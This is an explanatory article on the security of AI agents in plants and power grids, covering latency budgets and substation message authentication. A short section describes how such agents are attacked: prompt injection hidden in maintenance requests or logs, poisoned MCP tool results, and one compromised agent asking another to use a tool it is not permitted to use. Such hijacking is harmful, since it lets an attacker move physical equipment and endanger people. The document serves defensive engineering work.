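# Security of AI agents in cyber-physical systems: how timing and limited computing power constrain defences

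## Industrial and grid control, and the AI agents working in it

A cyber-physical system uses computers and networks to sense and control a physical process, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office and business computing (IT). Refineries, waterworks, railways and the heating systems of large buildings depend on OT. Most OT follows fixed rules written by engineers, but companies are now adding AI agents, which use a learned model to choose actions and carry them out through tools or control interfaces. Some agents run on language models like those behind ChatGPT, while others are controllers trained by trial and error in a simulator.

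An attacker who gains influence over such an agent may be able to move real equipment. A plant or grid can use only some of the defences available in office computing, because time and on-site computing power are limited, the process must keep running, and every command has a physical effect.

### The control loop

Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide. A gas plant washes them out with a liquid called amine, then heats the liquid with steam in a second column to drive the gases off so that it can reuse the amine. A control loop keeps that column at the right temperature. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value the operator wants, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the steam valve, makes the correction, and the loop repeats.

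The calculation is usually short. In proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in the process industries, the controller takes the error e, which is the setpoint minus the measurement, and computes the valve signal u:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer tunes for the process. The Kp term responds to the present error, the Ki term to error that has persisted, and the Kd term to how fast the error is changing. Suppose the setpoint is 120 °C and the sensor reads 117 °C. The error is +3 °C, so the valve opens further. If an attacker makes the sensor report 123 °C instead, the error becomes −3 °C and the unaltered controller closes the valve, even though the column is already too cold.

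The device that runs the formula is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets actuators. Loops can also be nested: a loop that controls temperature may supply the setpoint for a faster loop that controls steam flow. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

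A substation on the power grid has the same loop with different parts. The sensors are instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage of a high-voltage line down to levels that electronics can measure. A protective relay compares these values with limits an engineer has set. When a tree falls on the line and the current jumps, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, which cuts the damaged section off from the rest of the grid. The relay's own programming triggers this, without an instruction from the control centre.

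Supervisory control is the slower layer above the local devices. It changes setpoints and operating modes while local controllers run the fast loops. A plant on a single site usually uses a distributed control system (DCS). Grids and pipelines, which spread over long distances, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). In a NIST example, a SCADA control centre collects data from its field stations every 5 or 60 seconds and sends them new setpoints as required. Operators follow the process on screens, adjust setpoints and take over by hand when something goes wrong.

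Many hazardous plants have another layer, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. Designers traditionally kept this system physically separate from everything else, but NIST notes that some newer versions exchange data with the ordinary control system, so an engineer cannot assume they are separate.

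### The Purdue levels and the uses of AI

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers with the Purdue Model, which runs from level 0, the sensors and actuators, to level 5, the company's business networks. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the model to sort uses of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The table condenses their list.

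| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Data for training predictive models or for spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units, which link a field site to its control centre | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
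| 3: site-wide supervisory | Databases of past measurements, production management systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Business IT | Agents and language models for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which take measurements and return a number or category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within 30 days. Language models mostly belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the OT network.

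The agencies describe these as examples of established and potential uses, so the table isn't a complete list. It lists agents only at levels 4 and 5, and none that change setpoints. At least one company had already used agents below level 4 when the guidance appeared.

### Adviser, supervisor, controller

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a cycle. The agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing commands or using tools, updates its memory and begins again. This cycle resembles the PID loop but differs in the reasoning step. An engineer can work out the output of a PID formula by hand, whereas an agent can put together a sequence of actions that nobody wrote down beforehand. Errors can also build up from one round to the next, and some of the actions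 may be irreversible.

The harm a bad output can do depends on what stands between the agent and the equipment. An agent acting as an adviser recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. A supervisor changes setpoints or operating modes by itself, and conventional controllers carry out the change within any limits engineers have set. A controller sends its output to the actuators in every cycle of the fast control loop, with no person and perhaps no other software in between.

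The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, has been testing language models that help coordinate planned maintenance outages for lines and transformers so that the grid stays secure. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes the project, a collaboration with the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). It began publicly in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI first spent several months listening to more than 200 CAISO staff, then trained its models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The model works on requests for planned work and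 does not directly control the devices that switch the lines. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still describes the project as a pilot.

The closest example of a supervisor is Experion Cognition, a control platform that Honeywell and the plastics producer Borouge International ran in a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes the platform in the companies' own words. Its agents look for abnormal situations, recommend responses and take automated decisions on the operator's behalf. Honeywell does not specify which setpoints, if any, the agents may change, so the label "supervisor" is provisional. Borouge plans more demonstrations before deciding how far to extend the system.

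Honeywell also expects the agents to let less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would, and to let each operator oversee a larger area. This helps where experienced staff are retiring, but it also weakens the human check on the agent, because an operator who relies on its judgment is less able to notice when that judgment is wrong.

Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, the amine process described above, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own trials. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and checked their reliability before connecting them to the plant's existing control system, whose safety functions remain available. The companies then introduced the agents in three phases. In early results, the plant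 used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and around 5 percent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions.

The agents at Fadhili are past the trial stage, since they are commissioned and running, but a detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. Yokogawa gives no cycle time. A column full of hot liquid generally responds much more slowly than a power line with a fault, so direct control by an agent does not necessarily mean control within milliseconds.

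Some agents affect the control loop without running in it. In November 2026 Siemens launched an engineering agent for one of its distributed control systems, which is used in chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. The agent explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules from engineering data. Its role is advisory, but if the engineer reviewing its work missed a faulty module, that module would keep running in the plant after the agent had finished.

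Everyday use in the power sector is more modest. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. This is a serious security gap because such a utility would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Real-time help for grid operators is further off, at least in publicly funded work. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes it as something the US Department of Energy is funding under its Genesis Mission programme.

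### Ways to attack an agent

The oldest route is falsified sensor data, as in the steam valve example. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that generative models make it more dangerous. An attacker can now synthesise new readings consistent with the physics of the process, instead of replaying an old recording, which a detector might recognise.

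Prompt injection works on agents that read language. The attacker hides instructions in text or data that the agent will process, such as a maintenance request or a log file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. A programmable logic controller (PLC) has no comparable weakness because it does not treat the contents of a document as instructions.

Agents also depend on tools, which many reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language-model application call outside software and data sources. Whoever controls such a tool can feed the agent false results. Hatami and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a malicious update made an MCP server secretly copy every email it processed to an attacker.

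When several agents work together, one compromised agent can mislead the others. It can also bypass the isolation the designer intended by asking another agent to use a tool that the compromised agent isn't permitted to use. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a milder version that needs no attacker, in which small errors in one agent's output spread as other agents build on them.

Stolen access is the type of attack most familiar from IT security. A thief with the agent's password or key can do whatever the agent's account permits, so the theft can do more damage if the account has more rights than the job requires. Attackers may also use a cloned voice or a fabricated image to persuade an operator to approve an action they would otherwise refuse.

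An attacker can craft inputs that make a model compute for so long that even a correct answer arrives too late to be useful.

### Safety and availability before confidentiality?

Writers on industrial security usually explain the field by contrasting OT with IT. They argue that confidentiality comes first in IT, where a company will readily shut down a server to stop a leak, but that safety and availability come first in OT, so many standard defences are unsuitable.

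NIST's guide, known by its number SP 800-82, supports most of this. The current edition is revision 3, of September 2023. It ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality in OT, with safety as an overriding priority, and it states flatly that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable". The reasons are practical ones:

- An office can usually reboot a computer, while many industrial processes run continuously and their owners must plan outages days or weeks ahead.
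- Late or irregular responses are often tolerable in IT and unacceptable in much of OT.
- Industrial devices may have too little memory or processing power for added security functions.
- Owners keep OT components for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for typical IT, so today's limits will last.

NIST's ranking differs from the slogan by placing integrity next to availability. This is important for AI agents because false readings, injected instructions and corrupted tool results all attack the integrity of the information an agent uses, and they can cause harm while every machine in the plant stays online.

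The guide also makes weaker claims than the people who quote it. NIST calls the differences "typical" and leaves the acceptable delay to be set for each installation. It notes that OT increasingly uses standard computers, operating systems and network protocols, and that many of the security controls in its general catalogue apply to OT as written. The edition predates all the deployments described above. NIST began work on a fourth revision with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which lists AI among the technologies that may get new or expanded guidance.

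The contrast therefore needs to be tested at each level. It describes the relay and the steam valve well, but it fits the Californian outage assistant rather badly, since a restart there would probably only delay a planner. Confidentiality is also not always the lowest priority. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and control logic remain valuable to an adversary for years, and an agent that helps engineers or planners may need to read those files.

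## Latency budgets: how long a defence may take

The control loop has to wait while a defence checks an agent's inputs or commands. Engineers can calculate the longest delay a given process can tolerate, which ranges from microseconds to many minutes. A defence that is too slow to use at one Purdue level may therefore cause no noticeable delay at another.

### Deadlines and worst cases

Latency is the delay between a cause and its effect, such as the time from a sensor reading to the movement of a valve. Engineers call variation in this delay jitter. In *Case Study*, Ross, Bettler and colleagues (2022) apply these definitions to the circuits that trip circuit breakers. They advise designers to find out the largest variation as well as the typical delay, and to redesign the system if the application cannot tolerate that variation.

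A deadline is the latest time at which a result is still useful. If the deadline is hard, as for a relay's order to open a breaker, a single late result counts as a failure. If it is soft, as for a forecast of next month's maintenance, a late result only loses some of its value. For hard deadlines, the relevant figure is the worst-case time, the longest a task can take.

Suppose a control loop runs every 10 ms, and a security check takes 1.5 ms in 99 runs out of 100 but 50 ms in the other. The check averages just under 2 ms, but because the loop runs 100 times a second, the check misses the 10 ms deadline about once a second. Each time, the actuator goes five cycles without a fresh command. Speeding up the 99 quick runs would not prevent these overruns.

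Substation requirements limit how often messages can arrive late and by how much. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, allows 3 ms for a message that trips a breaker. According to *Understanding and Validating Ethernet Networks for Mission-Critical Protection, Automation, and Control Applications* (Chelluri, Dolezilek and colleagues, 2014), the network must meet that limit 99.9999 percent of the time and deliver the remaining messages within 18 ms. A security check that pushed one message in a thousand past 3 ms would cause 1,000 times the permitted rate of late messages.

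Worst-case delays are also hard to measure, because they tend to occur when something else has broken. Chelluri and colleagues give the example of a ring of ten network switches. Two communicating devices can connect to it through 45 different pairs of switches, and any one of its 20 switches and links can fail, which makes 900 combinations. In 285 of them, the failure interrupts the path, and messages wait while the network finds another route.

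A low average delay can hide the risk of missing a deadline. *Evaluation of Time-Critical Communications for IEC 61850-Substation Network Architecture* (Altaher, Mocanu and Thiriet, 2015) reports average delays for protection messages on a laboratory network of 26 µs at 30 percent load and 310 µs at 50 percent. Both are far below the 3 ms limit, but the delay grew about twelvefold while the load did not even double. An attacker can raise the load by flooding the network.

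### Deriving the budget from the physics

Feedback works because the correction pushes against the error. If the error rises and falls as a smooth wave, a correction that lags by half a cycle (180 degrees) pushes in the same direction as the error and makes it worse. If the correction is also as large as the error, the oscillation no longer dies out.

Two numbers describe how close a control loop is to instability. The crossover frequency ω is the frequency at which a signal returns from a trip around the loop at its original size. It is roughly the frequency of the fastest disturbance the loop can correct. The phase margin φ is how much more lag the loop could take at that frequency before its total lag reaches 180 degrees.

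A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ωτ radians. The loop reaches the edge of instability when this shift uses up the whole phase margin, so ωτ = φ, and the longest tolerable delay is

τ = φ / ω

The course notes *Delay and delay margin* call this quantity the delay margin. It counts only delay that the engineer had not already included when working out φ. A phase margin of 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, is the recommended minimum in O'Reilly's *Process Control*, and gives these limits:

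- about 10 ms for a fast loop with a crossover frequency of 100 rad/s
- 105 ms at 10 rad/s
- about 1 s at 1 rad/s

Tuning affects how much delay a control loop can tolerate. In one exercise from the notes, a loop with a phase margin of about 100 degrees and a crossover frequency of 0.5 rad/s tolerates 3.49 s of delay. A controller that responds ten times as strongly raises the crossover frequency to 5 rad/s and cuts the phase margin to 85 degrees, which reduces the tolerable delay to 0.296 s. A company that retunes a plant for tighter control therefore leaves less time for security checks.

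Control gets worse long before the loop becomes unstable. Liquid Instruments' *assessing stability in feedback control loops* describes how a feedback loop can amplify a disturbance, particularly when the loop contains delay. At the crossover frequency, the amplification is 1 / (2 sin(φ/2)), where φ is the phase margin. With a margin of 60 degrees, the disturbance keeps its original size. At 45 degrees it grows by about 30 percent, at 30 degrees it nearly doubles, and at 10 degrees it is almost six times as large.

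A cautious engineer would use only part of the margin. If the margin may fall from 60 degrees to 45, the added delay can take up 15 degrees, which is one twenty-fourth of a cycle. The three loops above then tolerate added delays of 2.6 ms, 26 ms and 0.26 s. No standard sets the 15-degree figure, but it gives a more realistic budget than the point of instability does.

### Time scales in plants and grids

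The table compares common tasks. Sampled measurements are the digital readings of current and voltage that instruments send to protective relays. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists their standard rates. A PLC scan is one pass through the PLC's cycle. Frequency control keeps the grid at 50 or 60 Hz by adjusting generators' output, and economic dispatch selects the generators that can meet demand most cheaply.

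| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled measurements | 208 µs between messages at a common rate, 10.4 µs at the fastest | Hussain and colleagues |
| Relay trip message | Delivery within 3 ms | Chelluri and colleagues |
| PLC scan | Often 10 to 100 ms | Common practice; some machines need faster scans |
| Operator's command in a substation | Delivery within 500 ms | Chelluri and colleagues |
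| Frequency control by a control centre | A new signal every 2 to 6 s | Common practice in North America |
| Supervisory polling | Every 5 or 60 s | NIST's SCADA example |
| Economic dispatch | Every 5 minutes | Common practice in US markets |
| Heating and ventilation | Minutes to tens of minutes | Slow response of a building's temperature |

Engineers quote both 3 ms and 4 ms for protection messages, mostly because they measure different parts of the path. The 3 ms limit runs from the sending device's logic to the receiving device's logic, including message processing at both ends. In *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues designed a system that keeps working when an attacker controls one of its relays. Their limit covers a longer path, from the sampled measurements to the trip at the breaker, and is a quarter of a power cycle, or 4.167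 ms at 60 Hz.

Altaher and colleagues give "less than four milliseconds" for the messages, which is probably the same quarter cycle, rounded down. On a 50 Hz grid such as Europe's, a quarter cycle is 5 ms. For a defence that checks messages, 3 ms is the figure to use, because the check is part of the processing at each end. This limit rules out RSA digital signatures, which take several milliseconds to verify.

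### Dividing the budget

Security gets what the other stages leave over:

time for checks = total budget − (sensing + network + agent + actuator)

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Latency Implications for Grid Communications* (2024) divides the network's share of the delay into four parts: the time a signal takes to travel the distance, the time a device takes to put the data on the line, the time packets wait in queues, and the time each switch or router takes to process them. Firewalls that inspect the contents of packets add to the processing time. Distance adds about 1 ms for every 200 km of optical fibre. In the department's sample measurement, a round trip over an internet connection took 12 to 14 ms, which is more than a loop at 100 rad/s can tolerate before it becomes unstable. An agent in a distant data centre therefore cannot run such a loop, however fast its model is.

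This example uses the loop at 10 rad/s, with its cautious budget of 26 ms. We assume that the engineer calculated the 60-degree margin without any delay in the loop. The times below are illustrative.

| Stage | Typical time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, including the wait for the next sample | 3 ms | 5 ms |
| Network, both directions | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Agent, a small learned controller | 0.1 ms | 1 ms |
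| Actuator | 5 ms | 8 ms |
| Left for security checks | About 16 ms | 6 ms |

All the checks together have to fit into 6 ms, even in the worst case. A designer who looked only at typical times would choose a check that takes 15 ms, which would overrun the budget whenever the network was busy. If the agent were a language model that needed 2 s, no time would be left for checks.

Even when machinery is slow, a defence can have very little time to run. Power Systems Design's *IEC 61850 increases grid reliability* reports a test in which devices switched a circuit from one supply to another. The engineers wanted the transfer to finish within five power cycles, or 83.3 ms. Opening the first switch took 38 ms, the message 3 ms and closing the second switch 41 ms. The total was 82 ms, nearly all of it mechanical movement, which left 1.3 ms for any added security.

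The stages can also interfere with one another. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), a language model shared a processor with the software that controlled a robot's motors. The control software missed 74 percent of its periodic deadlines when it could not interrupt the model. A security model that shares a processor with a controller could also make it miss deadlines, even if the model is outside the control path.

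### How fast agents respond

Small learned controllers are fast because they perform the same short calculation each time. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) trained ten of them on a simulated grid, one for each generator. After a short circuit, each controller charges or discharges a battery to steady its generator. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials. A decision took 0.056 ms on an ordinary processor, compared with a control step of 10 ms and a limit of 33.33 ms for reporting sensor data. A controller like this can run within a PLC scan or a fast generator loop and leave almost all of the time budget for the other stages.

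Larger models are much slower. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a smaller model built to control robots, on 74 matched tasks. The median time from the latest observation to the next action was 0.11 s for π0.5 and 31.9 s for GPT-6 Astra. In the middle half of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's time ranged from 4.8 to 46.8 s. GPT-6 Astra was also more capable. In a comparison across five groups of tasks, it completed every task that π0.5 completed, as well as others.

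The 15-degree allowance lets a delay take up one twenty-fourth of a cycle, so a loop can only correct disturbances that last at least 24 times as long as the agent's response. That minimum is 2.6 s for π0.5 and about 13 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is therefore suited to heating a building or adjusting a slow production target, but it is far too slow to answer a frequency-control signal every few seconds.

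Most of the delay comes from repeated calls to the model. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the approximation

T ≈ N (t_model + t_tool + t_net)

where N is the number of calls and the terms in brackets are the time that each call spends on the model, on tools and on the network. The same survey explains why published success rates can mislead: many simulators pause while the model is thinking, so they test what it decides but not whether it decides in time. A real process keeps moving, and the agent acts on an observation that has aged by the whole length of T.

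In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (2026), a single language-model call took 2.0 to 4.7 s on average. Five calls in sequence would take 10 to 24 s, not counting time for tools. Response times also vary widely. An agent that takes part in meetings, described in *Speak for Me* (2026), took 21.14 s on average to respond, but one response in twenty took longer than 36.49 s, so it would regularly miss a 30 s deadline even though its average is below 30 s.

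Training can shorten a language model's response time. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters took 1.65 to 2.49 s to produce a flight command, and a version trained for the task took 95 to 144 ms. The trained version is fast enough for some supervisory loops, but not for a relay. Response time depended strongly on the length of the input, so added text alone can delay an answer.

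Designers often avoid the latency problem by giving the language model only the slow decisions. In *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026), a language model schedules mechanical voltage equipment a day ahead, while a learned controller adjusts solar inverters in real time. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose a similar split for process plants. They consider cloud-hosted models suitable where each decision may take tens of seconds, and rule language models out where the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds.

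Few defences take too long for these slow loops. A guard model, which is a separate model that screens the agent's inputs or outputs for attacks, would add 6 to 15 percent to GPT-6 Astra's median response time if it needed one call of 2.0 to 4.7 s. A simple fixed check would take almost no time. The memory module in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* is not a security tool, but it does a calculation of comparable size and took 0.04 ms on average and 0.075 ms at the 99th percentile. The common claim that industrial control has no time for security is mostly false for language-model agents that set targets every few minutes, though it is true for relays and fast local loops.

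### When an emergency shortens the budget

A loop can have ample time on an ordinary day and almost none in an emergency. Suppose an agent revises a grid's economic dispatch every five minutes. The agent takes 32 s to decide and a guard model takes another 5 s, which leaves more than four minutes. That margin could nearly disappear if a power station supplying 5 percent of the system's power failed.

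The other generators make up the difference from the energy of their spinning rotors, and they slow down. At first the frequency falls at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the share of power lost. H is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply the system's full rated power from their stored energy alone. With f₀ = 60 Hz, ΔP = 0.05 and H = 5 s, the frequency drops by 0.3 Hz every second. Many North American grids start to disconnect customers automatically at 59.5 Hz. If nothing responded before then, the frequency would reach that level in 1.7 s, or in 0.8 s on a grid with half as much spinning mass.

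The agent would still be working on its answer half a minute into a grid emergency. Governors, the devices that regulate a generator's speed, respond automatically in the first seconds. The agent is needed afterwards, when the grid needs new reserves and a new dispatch, and it then has minutes to respond. Its slowness is acceptable as long as it cannot weaken the fast devices beforehand. If it could change the governors' settings or drain the batteries held in reserve, an attacker could use it to prepare a failure long before the emergency, with commands that looked routine at the time.

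Letting the agent skip its security checks in an emergency would save about 5 s, but its decision would still come too late to counter the frequency drop. Skipping the checks would also give attackers a reason to stage an emergency.

Some emergencies fall between these extremes. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that repairs faults in a simulated network. After the network lost a line, the voltage at two points rose to 7 and 9 percent above normal, exceeding the 5 percent limit. In its second round of reasoning, the agent lowered the generators' setpoints, and a new calculation showed no violations. At 2.0 to 4.7 s per model call, two rounds would take 4 to 9 s, which is probably fast enough for a moderate overvoltage. But the agent may use up to 50 rounds, which would take 100 to 235 s.

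A designer can limit that worst case with a timer that hands control to a conventional fallback controller when the agent is late. Vyas and colleagues cap the number of attempts for a similar reason. To set the time limit, the designer has to take the time available in the fastest emergency the agent is responsible for and subtract the time the fallback controller needs to act.

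## Checking messages within milliseconds

Digital substations are the best-measured example of how a deadline limits which defences engineers can use. IEC 61850 allows 3 ms for a trip message, and researchers have timed signatures, message authentication codes (MACs) and learned detectors against that limit.

### GOOSE and Sampled Values

Sampled Values, one of the standard's two kinds of fast message, carry the current and voltage readings that relays use. A merging unit, which digitises the output of the instrument transformers, usually sends 4,000 of these messages a second on a 50 Hz grid and 4,800 on a 60 Hz grid. Each message has a counter that restarts every second.

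Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event (GOOSE) messages carry events and commands. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) describes how a relay processes Sampled Values and, if it finds a fault, publishes a GOOSE message. The merging unit at the circuit breaker receives the message and trips the breaker.

A GOOSE sender gets no confirmation that its message arrived, so it repeats the message, quickly at first and then at intervals that double until the sender is back at its steady rate. Each message has a status number, which rises when something changes, and a sequence number, which counts the repeats.

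Both kinds of message run directly on Ethernet, without the internet protocols, to save time. Neither has built-in authentication because the designers expected the network to be isolated, as Moore explains in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026). But many substations now have larger, connected networks, and any device on such a network can send a trip order that looks genuine.

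An agent in a control centre may never handle a GOOSE message, but its information about the grid depends on them. If an attacker forges a message reporting that a closed breaker is open, the agent may try to restore power to a line that never lost it. Agents can also trigger these messages. *CritBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated substation device, where a well-formed command from the agent can open or close a breaker or change a protection threshold. The agent sends the command over a slower protocol in the same standard, and the device publishes its own GOOSE messages.

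### From signatures to shared keys

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers the security of these messages in a separate standard, IEC 62351-6. The first version, a technical specification (IEC, 2007), recommended digital signatures. The sender signs each message with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. This suits a message with many receivers, because each device can verify signatures without being able to forge them.

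Farooq, Hussain and Ustun report in *Performance evaluation and analysis of IEC 62351-6 probabilistic signature scheme* that the specification called for a form of RSA that mixes random data into each signature. In *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer measured 4.3 ms for this scheme on a laptop processor. They also collected earlier figures for plain RSA, which took 5 to 7 ms on one single-board computer and 10 to 12 ms on another. Most of the machines were too slow for the 3 ms limit, which includes processing at both ends, even though some of the figures leave out verification. These tests used 1,024-bit keys, and the 2,048-bit keys that NIST was recommending by 2013 take longer.

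One server needed only 0.3 ms, so the obstacle was partly the modest hardware in substations. But Sampled Values commonly arrive every 208 µs, too often for even that server to have signed each one.

A MAC is much faster to compute, taking between 4 and 53 µs in the figures that Elbez and colleagues collected. For thirteen years, the specification had recommended a check that most substation hardware could not finish in time. In October 2020, a full international standard, IEC (2020), replaced the specification and moved to MACs, with two standard algorithms, HMAC-SHA256 and AES-GMAC.

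Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, describe how the check works once the sender and receivers share a secret key k:

1. The sender takes the message M and a fresh value IV, which makes every calculation unique, and computes a tag, T = MAC(k, IV, M).
2. It sends the message with IV, the tag and a number that identifies the key.
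3. The receiver computes its own tag from k and from the IV and message it received.
4. If the two tags match, the receiver accepts the message. Otherwise it discards the message and raises an alarm.

If an attacker changes "closed" to "open" in transit, the tags no longer match, and the attacker cannot compute a matching tag without k.

However, the receiver now has the same key as the sender, so any device in the group can forge a message from any other. Signatures prevented this. A separate key for each pair of devices would also prevent it, but a GOOSE message can have hundreds of receivers and would need a tag for each. With 200 receivers and 32-byte tags, the tags alone would take up 6,400 bytes, more than four times what a standard Ethernet frame can carry.

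An AI agent that only reads GOOSE messages needs the shared group key to verify them itself, and anyone who hijacks the agent can then use that key to forge trip orders. It is safer for a separate device to verify the messages and pass their contents to the agent, so that the agent never holds the key.

### Preparing the proof in advance

Substation messages are predictable enough for a sender to do most of the cryptography beforehand. Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023) use this predictability in *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* to stop receivers from forging messages while avoiding slow signatures.

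The sender lists the messages it might soon have to send and attaches a secret random number to each. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every entry. It then hashes these fingerprints together in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single value remains, called the root. The sender distributes the root with a MAC made from a key it has not yet revealed. When it has to send one of the listed messages, it includes the message's random number, the few hashes needed to recompute the root, and the key. The receivers can then check both the message and the root. A forger cannot use the revealed key, because receivers accept only a root that arrived before the sender revealed it.

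On a small single-board computer, verification took several microseconds, compared with 2,500 µs for a common elliptic-curve signature. Preparation limits the method, because a message with n unpredictable yes/no fields has 2ⁿ possible versions and the sender must prepare them all. Preparing 32 versions, enough for five such fields, took 210 to 250 µs. Ten fields would need 1,024 versions and roughly 32 times the work. The preparation time can be acceptable for a trip order, since the sender can prepare between events. The method is poorly suited to Sampled Values, because their readings are hard to predict exactly and the next message is often due in 208 µs.

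### Four attacks on a test substation

Herath and colleagues compared three defences for GOOSE: a MAC check, rules about the order and timing of messages, and both together, with the MAC check first. They used a testbed at Virginia Tech that combined a real-time simulation of a power system with a merging unit, two industrial relays and a program that carried out the attacks.

In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine trip order and sends it again later. In a masquerade attack, the attacker writes a new order with the status and sequence numbers the receiver expects next. The flooding attack sent 1,000 malicious messages a second, whereas normal GOOSE traffic is well below 100 a second. In the last attack, genuine messages were lost before they reached the receiver.

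| | MAC check | Rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Masquerade | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
| Flooding | Blocked | Failed | Blocked |
| Dropped messages | Missed | Detected, not restored | Detected, not restored |
| Average time | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.54 ms |
| Longest time | 0.64 ms | 0.40 ms | 0.88 ms |

The MAC check detects a masquerade by its wrong tag, even though the message follows the rules. It doesn't detect a replayed message, because the tag is genuine, but the message's old numbers break the rules.

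Flooding got past the rules, and it also made the rule-based check discard legitimate messages. The check rejected the malicious messages at first, but then lost track of the numbering. An attacker could exploit a defence like this to block a real trip order. Checking the MAC first avoids the problem because forged messages never reach the rules.

None of the defences could recover a dropped message. If the first few messages about a fault go missing, the breaker opens late and the fault has more time to damage equipment. Herath and colleagues suggest a second network path, so that a copy still arrives.

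The times fit the deadline, since creating and checking the tag together add less than 2 ms. However, the checks ran in a simulated relay on an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory. They could run faster with optimised software or more slowly on an old embedded processor. The longest observed times are also not a guaranteed upper limit.

The flooding result depends on the rate of the attack. At 0.38 ms per message, a device that checks messages one at a time can handle about 2,600 per second, but a 100 Mbit/s network can carry more than 50,000 messages of 200 bytes per second. A faster flood could therefore overwhelm the MAC check, and the network switches would have to limit the traffic before it reached the relay.

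### Thousands of measurements a second

A check that takes 380 µs is too slow for messages that arrive every 208 µs, so Hussain and colleagues built a faster one for Sampled Values. They tested it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which they chose to represent modest substation hardware.

For a 120-byte input, HMAC took 9.8 µs on average and AES-GMAC 4.9 µs. Chaskey-12, an algorithm designed for small processors, took 0.5 µs after the researchers optimised how it was compiled. They also applied the MAC only to the counter and the readings, the parts of a message that change. The receiver compares the other fields with stored values.

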